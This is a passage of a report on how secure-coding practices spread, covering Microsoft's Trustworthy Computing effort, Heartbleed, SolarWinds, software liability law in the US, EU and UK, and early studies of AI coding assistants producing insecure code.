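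Safe defaults greatly reduce the number of people who must be persuaded, but someone still has to be persuaded to create them. A few browser makers could push millions of websites towards encryption, and one team could change how Android's programmers write new code. Those people need a reason to act. Google suffered the consequences of Android's memory errors, but many software makers suffer little from theirs. Help Net Security notes that CISA's review contains no explanation of why years of voluntary pledges have achieved so little.

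## Major incidents: case histories of organisations after a breach

A serious attack can give a software maker a reason to act that it lacked before. Microsoft changed how it wrote software after two worms spread through its products in 2001, and OpenSSL, a neglected encryption library, recovered after a flaw in it exposed much of the web in 2014. These cases are well known because the responses were dramatic. Firms that patched one hole and changed nothing else rarely get a case history, so a survey of ordinary programmers is a better guide to what usually follows a breach.

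### Microsoft after the worms of 2001

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone's help, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. A member of the company's security response team recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the worms pushed the team to breaking point and showed how few resources Microsoft gave to security.

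Microsoft already knew about the problem in early 2000, when it set up a group to eliminate vulnerabilities from its products. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the next major effort as the company's third security initiative in a year, and thought it more likely to succeed than the others, partly because it came from the company's leadership. Personal contact helped too. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard describes a two-hour meeting in December 2001 to explain vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman. Howard gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a new book he had co-written, and Gates read it within days.

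In a memo on 15 January 2002, Gates told all full-time staff that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He cited a change to the email program Outlook as a good example. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and countered that Microsoft had made that change only after years of public humiliation.

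The company then stopped work on Windows. Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, described the process to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. A smaller team had tried a halt in late 2001, and managers had approved a plan for Windows in December, before the memo. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 staff in ten sessions. From 1 February until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They listed the ways an attacker might approach each component (threat modelling), then reviewed the code and tried to break it. A programmer had to sign off every file. Sample code got top priority because customers copy it into their own programs. Other teams, including Office and SQL Server, later stopped for a month or two each. Gates put the cost at more than $100 million by July, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M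 on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002).

In 2004 Microsoft turned this emergency effort into a routine process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the meeting to approve it finished early because the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said they were going to do it and would not discuss it any more.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process. A central security team assigns an adviser to each product. Programmers model threats during the design, scan their code with automated tools and test the program by fuzzing. The central team then reviews the product before release. Engineers also take security training every year. Microsoft requires the process for software that connects to a network, handles personal information or is used by organisations,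 but not for such things as games for very young children.

The password experiments varied one or two influences at a time. Microsoft's programmers got a clear request, training, tools, time and an inspection all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Measured results

Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows to go through most of this process. Microsoft (2005) reported that Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 had. eWeek reported 24 security bulletins for Server 2003 and 62 for Windows 2000, a fall of 61%. Code Red and Nimda had attacked Microsoft's web server. The 2003 version of that server needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that Windows did not install by default.

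Microsoft counted flaws in its own products and had no comparison group, but outsiders probably searched harder after the worms, which would have made the newer product look worse. Some of the improvement also came from changes to defaults. Lipner and Howard report that the final review had a significant effect on which features were switched on when Windows Server 2003 shipped. Switching off a flawed feature makes customers safer without programmers writing better code. Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim conclusively that the SDL worked, although they were less cautious by the end of the paper. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* also cites outside tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, which found significantly fewer vulnerabilities.

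*Musings* (2020), an editorial in the systems programmers' magazine *;login:*, judged that the 2002 halt "didn't work". It conceded that the worms slowed down, but pointed out that customers still had to install patches constantly. That is a demanding test, since Lipner and Howard never expected flawless software and the SDL was meant to make flaws rarer and less severe. The evidence suggests that Microsoft met this more modest goal, at least for the first few years.

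### The break-in of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, it gives them a token, a piece of data with a digital signature that proves who they are. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to get into government and business accounts.

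The US government had a panel of officials and industry experts, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to investigate such incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped altogether after a large outage that year and had not finished an automatic system. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, in a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence.

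In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had stolen the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this account, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the theft had happened.

The Board quoted Gates's memo against Microsoft and suggested that its leaders consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially, much as Gates had done. None of the Board's seven reasons concerns whether programmers still followed the SDL, so they don't show that the norm of 2002 had worn off. Most concern how Microsoft ran its networks and cloud service, and how it dealt with the public. Managers certainly put something else ahead of security when they stopped replacing keys after an outage, but the company may have kept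 the habits it learned from the worms and failed to develop new ones when its business changed.

Microsoft began a repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, about 22 times the labour of the two-month Windows halt. The company called the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected that claim because Microsoft did not stop developing its main products this time.

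The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If the total has not changed, ten objectives are in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations. It also reports that default settings prevent 83% of its software build systems from downloading components from unapproved sources, and that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed compulsory security training. The first two figures are impressive, and the protections they describe work whether or not employees think about security. The training figure is much weaker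 evidence, since attendance doesn't prove that anyone works differently. None of the three figures measures whether attackers now succeed less often.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that websites and devices use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 the public learned of a flaw in it called Heartbleed. OpenSSL lets one computer check that its connection to another is still alive by sending a short message, which the other sends back. The sender also states the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

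*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) compares OpenSSL before and after the disclosure of the Heartbleed vulnerability. At the time of the disclosure, OpenSSL had no full-time programmers, a backlog of nearly 1,500 reported problems, and a foundation that received about $2,000 a year in donations. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, then started a fund with money from large technology companies. The fund paid for two full-time programmers, and other donations paid for two more. From July 2014, a core member had to review every change to the code. By December, the team had grown from two main programmers to fifteen members.

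To measure the effect, Walden fitted one straight line to the monthly figures before a cutoff date and another to those after it:

```
y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c)
```

Here y is the quantity measured, t is the month and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 afterwards. τ is the jump at the cutoff, and β₂ is the change in the line's slope. If Heartbleed had made no difference, both would be close to zero.

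| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | 46 | 169 |
| Contributors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Deepest nesting of instructions inside one another | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| Automated tests of single components | 42 | 152 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 |

The first two rows give the fitted lines' values at the cutoff. Most of the extra contributors made only one change each, but the amount of work more than tripled.

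The rise in reported vulnerabilities was good news. Of the 91 found from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were in older code, and the earlier count was low because few people had looked. Google's model, in which old code grows steadily safer, would have been badly wrong about OpenSSL. But the new code may have been worse than the count of five suggests, because people had had less time to find its flaws.

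OpenSSL's programmers had also lost a good habit. They recorded fixing bugs found by Coverity, a code-scanning tool, from 2006 until January 2009, but not again until 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed. They evidently knew about the tool, but it took a crisis and new staff to bring it back. They were still using it at the end of 2019. Most of the other improvements lasted too. The code kept getting simpler, though it started to grow again and its formatting became slightly less consistent.

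Because the money arrived with the shock, Walden's study cannot separate their effects, but two overstretched programmers probably could not have done all this without the money. The economic account of security predicts that an incident will have a lasting effect only where the maker bore much of the loss. OpenSSL's volunteers lost little apart from their reputation, but the companies that depended on the library had far more to lose, and some of them paid for the repairs. So a lasting effect depends instead on whether somebody who bears the loss can pay for the remedy or insist on it.

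Walden studied one project, interviewed one of its programmers and had no similar project for comparison. For the measures of code structure, Walden also chose the cutoff, February 2015, by looking for the jump in the graphs. A cutoff chosen this way is certain to show a jump, although the project's own announcements confirm that a big clean-up began that month.

### From SolarWinds to an executive order

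In December 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The hackers used the back door to get further into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. On 12 May 2021 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set security terms for companies selling software to the government and created the Cyber Safety Review Board.

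Five months is fast for a government. SolarWinds was clearly a large part of the motive, because the order required the new Board to begin with the attacks discovered in December 2020. There were other causes too. Hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers early in 2021, and a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline five days before Biden signed the order. The government was itself a victim, and unlike most customers it buys enough software to dictate terms.

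SolarWinds also drew attention to the security of build systems. The hackers had tampered with the system that assembled the product, and using parameterised queries and checking every buffer would not have stopped them. An incident makes people pay attention to whatever would have prevented it, which may have little to do with the most common mistakes.

### Breaches in ordinary teams

Ryan's survey covered less famous breaches. Of the 863 programmers who worked in organisations, 260 (30.1%) had experienced a breach in code they had written. About the same share knew of one in their organisation or team, and another 27% did not know whether there had been one.

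Ryan and colleagues report that more than half of the individuals and teams affected by a breach improved for the long term, about a quarter did not improve, and the remaining fifth or so improved for a few months and then gave up. One respondent described an employer's reaction as "ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL". Another had wanted to do more about security after a breach but "wasn't allowed to take the time to prioritise".

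These results are probably too optimistic, because people like to think that they learn from their mistakes and nobody checked the respondents' code. Ryan and colleagues asked whether the breach had affected how much respondents, or their organisation or team, prioritised security, not whether their practices had improved. They also could not tell how much respondents would have changed without a breach, in years when security was becoming more prominent anyway. Among the smaller studies they cite, two found that a breach can make people and teams more aware of security, but a third found an organisation that essentially ignored one.

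Even if we take the answers at face value, breaches change a profession slowly. If 30% of programmers have had a breach in their own code and slightly more than half of those changed permanently, direct experience has had a lasting effect on about one programmer in six.

Some organisations respond to each warning without learning anything general from it. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, describes a client whose website the author tested every year. According to the essay, the author found the same cross-site scripting hole each time, because the client had blocked only the latest attack. The client kept writing more complicated filters when it should have changed how the site displayed text.

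### What a breach costs in share price

If investors punished insecure companies heavily, executives would have a reason to improve security before suffering an incident themselves. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested whether investors punish software makers in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They compared each maker's share price after news of a vulnerability with the price expected from the wider market's movements. On average, the maker lost about 0.6% of its value, or $0.86 billion. Those two averages imply a typical company value of roughly $140 billion, so giant firms must have weighed heavily in the sample.

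A loss of 0.6% is real but easy to miss among the ordinary movements of a share price. The fall was larger when the maker had no patch ready. Investors therefore gave makers more reason to respond quickly than to prevent the flaw. The firms in the BSIMM also tended to leave prevention until later.

The American retailer TJX is a well-known example of how little a breach can cost in the long run. In 2007 it disclosed that hackers had stolen tens of millions of customers' card numbers. It paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. *Security Mindset* considers employers' descriptions of a breach as a threat to their existence in light of this case. Because TJX is a single company that sells clothes rather than software, the case shows only that a firm can comfortably survive a huge breach.

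### Beyond the organisation that was hit

The organisations closest to these incidents acted within months. Microsoft stopped work on Windows less than five months after Nimda appeared, and OpenSSL made code review compulsory three months after Heartbleed.

The response was weak further from the breaches, as diffusion theory predicts. Microsoft published the SDL in 2005 so that other companies could copy it. In Ryan's survey, only 23 of the 594 programmers who answered the question about coding standards named it. Some of the others may have used parts of it under another name, but programmers had not come to expect it of one another. Large companies had learned from Heartbleed that they relied on free software maintained with hardly any staff or money. When the flaw in Log4j was found seven years later, many of them were relying on that small free tool too.

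The lessons of incidents have reached other programmers more effectively through software. After the worms, Microsoft compiled Windows with an option that makes many buffer overflows crash the program instead of running the attacker's code, and offered the same option to its customers. In 2005 it added its own code-scanning tools to Visual Studio, the program many of those customers use to write software. Websites that used OpenSSL got its fixes by installing an update. People could benefit from these changes without knowing about the incidents that led to them.

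## Liability and regulation: the legal record

Microsoft and the companies that relied on OpenSSL paid for better security after a crisis had hurt them. Liability law could give other software makers the same motive before a crisis, by making them compensate customers harmed by insecure products. In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024) reviewed 123 writings on this idea, the earliest from 1967. Turner and Richardson (1999) observed that courts had yet to apply strict product liability to software, but wrote that the day was "certainly coming."

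The European Union's broad liability rules for insecure software apply from 9 December 2026. Such liability is therefore too new for anyone to have measured its effects. The available evidence comes from narrower rules and from people who have watched executives respond to them.

### Why customers could not recover their losses

Suppose a wholesaler buys a stock-control program that has an SQL injection hole. A criminal uses the hole to wipe the database, and the wholesaler loses a week's sales. The wholesaler would struggle to recover that loss from the program's maker in an American court.

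A software licence probably rules out a customer's claim against the maker, because makers usually sell on terms that absolve them of most liability, and customers accept those terms in order to use the product. In the 1990s, the court in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* upheld even "shrink-wrap" licences, which a customer accepts by opening the package.

The wholesaler might try to get round the contract by suing in tort, which covers harm whether or not the parties have a contract. But many American states follow the economic loss doctrine, under which a buyer whose loss from a product is purely financial can recover only what the contract allows, which here is nothing. The doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury, but insecure software seldom injures anyone. It makes sense where buyers can judge a risk and bargain over it, which buyers of software mostly can't.

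Even without these barriers, the wholesaler would have to prove negligence, meaning the maker took less care than a reasonable maker would. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. In a SQL injection case, the wholesaler could cite parameterised queries as the standard, but the maker might reply that many of its competitors also build queries by joining strings.

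In 1932, in a case that Hamin and colleagues cite, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for failing to take a precaution that few others in their industry took. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to pick up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A judge who followed that reasoning could hold a software maker liable for insecure code before secure coding became a norm.

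### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under strict liability, the wholesaler would not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Turner and Richardson explain that American law applies the strict rule to manufacturing defects but a test based on negligence to design defects. Much of the case would then depend on how the court classified a coding mistake. The security hole looks like a manufacturing defect if the programmer departed from a safe design, but like a design defect if nobody had ever specified safe queries.

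After decades of debate, scholars have not settled whether product liability or negligence is the better rule. Of the works Hamin and colleagues reviewed, 97 discussed product liability and 95 discussed negligence. Product liability had more supporters and more opponents.

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of liability. In the same sample, 56 works gave compensating victims as a goal and 41 gave making software safer, with 25 giving both. Strict liability is attractive for compensation because a careful maker's mistake costs the wholesaler as much as a careless maker's. For prevention, makers need to know what the law requires of them, and 34 of the works endorsed secure development standards as a basis for liability.

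A safe harbour gives a maker immunity from lawsuits if it can prove it followed such standards. Makers would know straight away what they had to do to avoid liability, instead of waiting years for courts to decide enough cases. But they would have no legal reason to do more than the standards require, and a list simple enough to audit may miss serious flaws; Hamin and colleagues point to the 2023 break-in at Microsoft.

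Lawmakers could also set a legal minimum by listing practices so bad that a court would presume negligence. *Standards for Software Liability* combines the two ideas. It proposes a minimum that depends on the product itself and draws on MITRE's list of common weaknesses, with a safe harbour for makers whose flaws don't breach that minimum. The wholesaler would probably win under this scheme, since SQL injection is on MITRE's list. A maker with a good development process would be protected from a claim over a subtle flaw that nobody had seen before. This line is close to Christey's distinction between unforgivable and forgivable vulnerabilities, and it suits SQL injection much better than memory errors in a large old product.

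Patches complicate any of these designs. Suppose the maker had released a fix a month before the attack and the wholesaler had not installed it. If the maker's liability ends when it releases a patch, it has a reason to patch quickly but less reason to prevent the flaw. If its liability continues, customers have less reason to install updates. Terrence August and Tunay Tunca have studied a compromise in which makers pay their customers' costs of installing patches. Few other scholars have worked on the problem, although many break-ins exploit unpatched software.

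### Cost, innovation and open-source authors

Critics of liability object that security costs money. One programmer Ryan interviewed imagined a firm that could not pay salaries because its software team had spent six months on security instead of building something to sell. The usual reply is that customers already pay for insecurity. CISA's review of several studies, which Hamin and colleagues cite, put the median cost of an incident at $50,000 to $250,000 and the mean, which a few ruinous incidents raise, at $400,000 to $7 million.

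One flaw in a popular product can harm thousands of customers at once, so liability for a single mistake might bankrupt a maker that had been only slightly careless. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that most American proposals concentrate on when a maker should be liable and say little about what happens once it is found liable. A cap on damages would protect makers from ruin, but a low cap would bring back the weak incentives that liability is supposed to fix.

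The objection about innovation is harder to assess. Hyperdimensional credits software with much of America's growth over the last two decades and warns that tort liability could bring this to a "dramatic halt". The programmer who imagined the firm with no money for salaries also feared that a competitor from an unregulated country would take all the regulated firms' customers while they did their paperwork. A law that covers everything sold in a market, wherever the maker is based, would largely prevent that. How much liability would slow innovation depends on what the law requires. Parameterised queries take almost no extra work in new code, so liability for omitting them would hardly slow firms down, but liability for every memory error in an existing product could be very expensive. Lawmakers could also exempt small firms, or start with products such as medical devices, where a flaw can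 kill.

Nine of the works in the Atlantic Council's sample discussed whether developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, should be liable, and none argued that they should be. Many of these developers are unpaid volunteers who might stop sharing their code if they could be sued for it. A popular project may also have hundreds of contributors, so it would be hard to decide whom to sue. Companies might also stop their employees from contributing security fixes. Hamin and colleagues suggest putting the duty on firms that build open-source code into the products they sell. Such a rule would have given the large companies that relied on OpenSSL a reason to look after it before Heartbleed.

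### The United States, 2021 to 2026

The US government first tried to improve software through its power as a customer. Rules stemming from President Biden's order of May 2021 required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed certain practices from the Secure Software Development Framework, a guide by the standards agency NIST. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the White House issued the instructions in September 2022 and approved the attestation form in March 2024, almost three years after the order.

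Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 went further and called for software makers to be held liable. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, explain that the plan relied on a standard of care, with a safe harbour for makers that met it. Congress never passed such a law. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the American proposals stalled for years because people could not agree on how to define the standard of care.

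CISA meanwhile asked companies to improve voluntarily. In May 2024 it announced that 68 software makers had signed its Secure by Design pledge, named after the policy that makers, not customers, should prevent flaws before a product ships. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists seven goals. Signatories would expand the use of logins that require more than a password, eliminate default passwords and entire categories of vulnerability, and get more customers to install patches. The other three goals involved giving people more information about flaws and intrusions. Only the goal on categories of vulnerability directly concerns how programmers write code.

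The pledge asked for a good-faith effort within a year. CISA let each company decide how to meet the goals and demonstrate progress, and a company could start with a few products. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that the agency would have little recourse if companies picked the goals they liked. Six months in, a senior CISA adviser told The Record that the pledge had "exceeded expectations". The evidence is mostly companies' own progress reports, which cannot show whether signatories' products became safer than anyone else's.

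CISA's list had grown to 267 companies by November 2024 and, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), to 367 by June 2026. It gained about 33 companies a month in the first six months and about five a month afterwards. Sign-ups would probably have sped up if companies had mainly been copying one another. The slowdown looks more like the result of an energetic recruiting campaign that weakened, perhaps because the government changed in January 2025.

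The Trump administration withdrew most of these requirements. Biden had wanted to write the supplier attestations into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts. According to the National Law Review, Trump's order of June 2025 scaled back the attestation mandates. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry took this as a sign that more rollbacks would follow. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, cancelled the attestation requirement, which he called "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Each agency now decides whether to ask suppliers for the attestation form or a list of a product's components.

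Steve Lipner, who directed security assurance at Microsoft during the Windows halt, now runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he disputes the charge that the requirement was burdensome. He argues that a company with a mature security programme was almost certainly doing the work already and only had to say so. He expects suppliers to spend more time on paperwork if every agency writes its own requirements. Vought had a stronger case for calling the requirement "unproven", since nobody had shown that the attestations made software safer. But the government cancelled the requirement less than two years after it approved the form, which left little time to find out.

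Trump's March 2026 strategy also departs from the plan to make software makers liable, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes the strategy's promise to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability". The phrase comes in a passage about easing regulation, so it probably means reducing companies' liability, although the wording could also mean increasing it.

Federal policy now puts more weight on dealing with flaws after they are found. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). CISA, which runs the pledge, has had no permanent director during Trump's second term. The second nominee, named in November 2026, could also have trouble winning Senate confirmation, according to *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller,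 2026).

Zabierek and Lord led CISA's Secure by Design programme. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign the programme's pledge. In November 2026, two and a half years after the first companies signed, they launched the Software Safety Institute. They still think the industry rewards speed over safety, and they want to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise the public's expectations of software makers. They also object that advice to patch faster makes customers work harder to make up for other people's mistakes. At the launch, they did not call the pledge a failure or explicitly demand liability.

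### The European Union's two laws

The EU has chosen both regulation and liability. The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for products with software and lets regulators punish makers that break the rules, even if nobody has been harmed. The new Product Liability Directive lets people sue if they have been harmed.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Breaking the Act's security or reporting rules | A defective product that harms someone |
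| Who acts | Regulators | The injured person, in court |
| What the maker pays | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Compensation |
| When it starts | Reporting on 11 September 2026, main duties on 11 December 2027 | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains the reporting duties, which are already in force. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. For a severe security incident, the final report is due a month after the full notification.

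The main duties will require makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. These duties have not been delayed so far; at the end of October 2026, Martin still gave December 2027 as their starting date. Makers of most products may assess themselves, while some critical products need an outside assessor. Only four works in the Atlantic Council's sample mentioned self-assessment, and none supported it. The Act also does not treat volunteers like companies. Organisations that support open-source projects get lighter duties as "stewards", which also begin in December 2027.

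The Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and makes liability strict. A maker can be liable even for harm caused by a missing security update. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court will presume that the product was defective. The Act's main duties should therefore work, once they take effect, like the minimum standard that some American scholars have proposed.

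The directive would not help the wholesaler. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A company that loses a week's sales because of an insecure program has no claim under the directive, though a person who loses family photographs may. Businesses suffer most of the financial losses from insecure software, so the EU's strict liability doesn't cover the largest category of harm. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act may influence makers of business software more.

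### Britain's promised consultation

Britain has mostly relied on voluntary codes. The exception is the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which since 2024 has imposed basic requirements on makers of consumer smart devices, including a ban on universal default passwords. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, would put duties on operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers but not on software developers in general.

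In its budget of 28 October 2026, the British government promised a consultation next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The pledge was a single bullet point in a 166-page document, but Martin describes it as the first of its kind by a British government. One cause was the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A parliamentary committee had also urged ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software makers legally binding, with penalties.

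In a separate review, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposes counting software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The consultation runs until 14 January. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has lobbied against liability for software makers, arguing that it would stifle innovation. Whatever Britain decides, its officials are expected to keep the rules compatible with the EU's, so companies that sell in both places may not notice much difference.

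### What moves executives

A law can change software only if the people who set a company's priorities respond to it. For a chapter called "Money. Or Jail Time.", Ryan interviewed 21 people about what makes executives care about secure code. Thirteen had volunteered during the survey of programmers, and eight were the researchers' contacts. Only three were senior managers and two were management consultants, while most of the rest were programmers. Much of the evidence is therefore what programmers believe about their bosses.

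All agreed that standards and laws make executives more likely to provide money and time for secure coding. The most informative account came from a manager who had assessed many companies as possible acquisitions. The manager said regulation was usually a major driver where security was well governed, and singled out the EU's data protection law, which bases fines on worldwide revenue. Regulated companies also tend to be larger and richer, which may explain part of the difference.

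Another interviewee compared insecure software to warehouses without fire escapes. Owners started building fire escapes when regulation and insurance made it more expensive not to. Insecure code is still cheap by comparison. After a big breach, a company might pay for a year of credit monitoring for 100,000 people and carry on as before.

Interviewees whose organisations had been attacked said the attacks led to more spending on general computer security, not on better code. Attacks on other companies sometimes prompted better questions. One managing director who had resisted taking security seriously came to a programmer's desk and asked, "Could that happen to us?"

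Jail time has been suggested because fines may not frighten the individuals in charge, since a wealthy executive can simply resign. Ryan notes that American regulators charged SolarWinds' head of security with fraud in 2023, shortly after the interviews ended. The regulators dropped the case two years later, so it was not much of a deterrent.

The interviews also support the concern that companies comply only on paper. One programmer said that under secure-coding policies it was too easy to write bad code that "ticked all the boxes". Another had secure coding among his annual goals but so little guidance that he asked the interviewer where to start. At one company, staff kept sensitive customer data in a secret spreadsheet, at top management's request, to get round precautions that auditors had checked. The manager who assessed acquisitions said that companies fear regulators less when they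 are about to fail.

Compulsory checks taught some people to write better code. During a mandatory audit, one consultant learned the right way to store passwords from an auditor who was happy to explain things. Another programmer said that compliance rules gave him an argument for demanding more resources from management. Liability or regulation might help a norm to form, though both cases depended on somebody who already wanted to do the job properly.

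### Measured effects of narrower rules

The programmers in Ryan's research knew the payment-card industry's security standard better than any other rule. One interviewee praised it as the work of people who "actually know what they're doing". But such testimony cannot show how many vulnerabilities the standard has prevented, and the companies that must follow it would have had reasons to take care anyway, because they handle card data.

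Breach-notification laws offer better evidence, because American states passed them at different times. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared changes in identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft due to breaches by about 6%. This modest effect need not come from better security, since people who hear that a thief has their data can also protect themselves. The laws also apply to organisations that hold data, whether or not they wrote the software that failed.

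Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson's study of American healthcare organisations found that early investment in security brought a smaller benefit when it came from outside pressure than when it was voluntary. This is some reason for caution about compulsion, which may lead organisations to spend on passing inspections without improving security much. Alternatively, the organisations that waited for pressure may have been worse at security to begin with.

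Britain's law on smart devices is only two years old, and there seems to be no study yet of whether it has reduced attacks. One advantage of the law is that an inspector can check for a default password by taking the device out of its box. A program's database queries are harder to check, so a rule about secure coding has to rely on makers' records, audits or what comes to light after an attack.

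The legal record doesn't settle whether liability would improve products even if programmers' attitudes stayed the same, as economists predict, or would mostly produce paperwork. The Cyber Resilience Act may provide a better test. Its reporting duties began 15 months before its main duties, so regulators will have a record of exploited flaws from before and after makers have to meet the new standards. Comparing the two periods will be difficult because AI tools are changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Regulators also may not publish enough detail for outsiders to make the comparison.

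## Secure coding when AI writes and checks the code

Courses, incidents and laws all work by changing what programmers and their employers do. AI may offer a shortcut, because it now writes much of the code. A coding agent takes on a whole task, reading the project's files, writing the code and testing it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI agents generate 75% of its new code, and a survey of more than 15,000 professional programmers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day. If agents used parameterised queries by default, many programmers who had never heard of SQL injection would use them too.

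### How a model learns insecure code

A coding agent runs on a large language model, which learns to write code from a large collection of existing programs. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, points out that nobody vets this collection for security, so models learn insecure patterns along with good ones. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the code-security company Veracode, notes that the collection even includes deliberately insecure applications written for teaching. The article also suggests that models do badly in Java because much Java code dates from before most programmers knew about SQL injection.

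Most requests describe only what the program should do. Someone who asks for a page that searches customer records seldom says how to build the query, so the model chooses the method. Similarly, the freelancers who stored passwords as plain text left out what the client had not asked for.

A client has to ask every new freelancer for secure code, but an AI developer can change a model for all its users at once. The developer can train the model further on secure code, or ask for security in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request.

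### Early assistants

The first widely used tools were assistants that suggested code while a programmer typed. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that in an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, programmers who used an assistant to write C made only about 10% more security mistakes than those without one.

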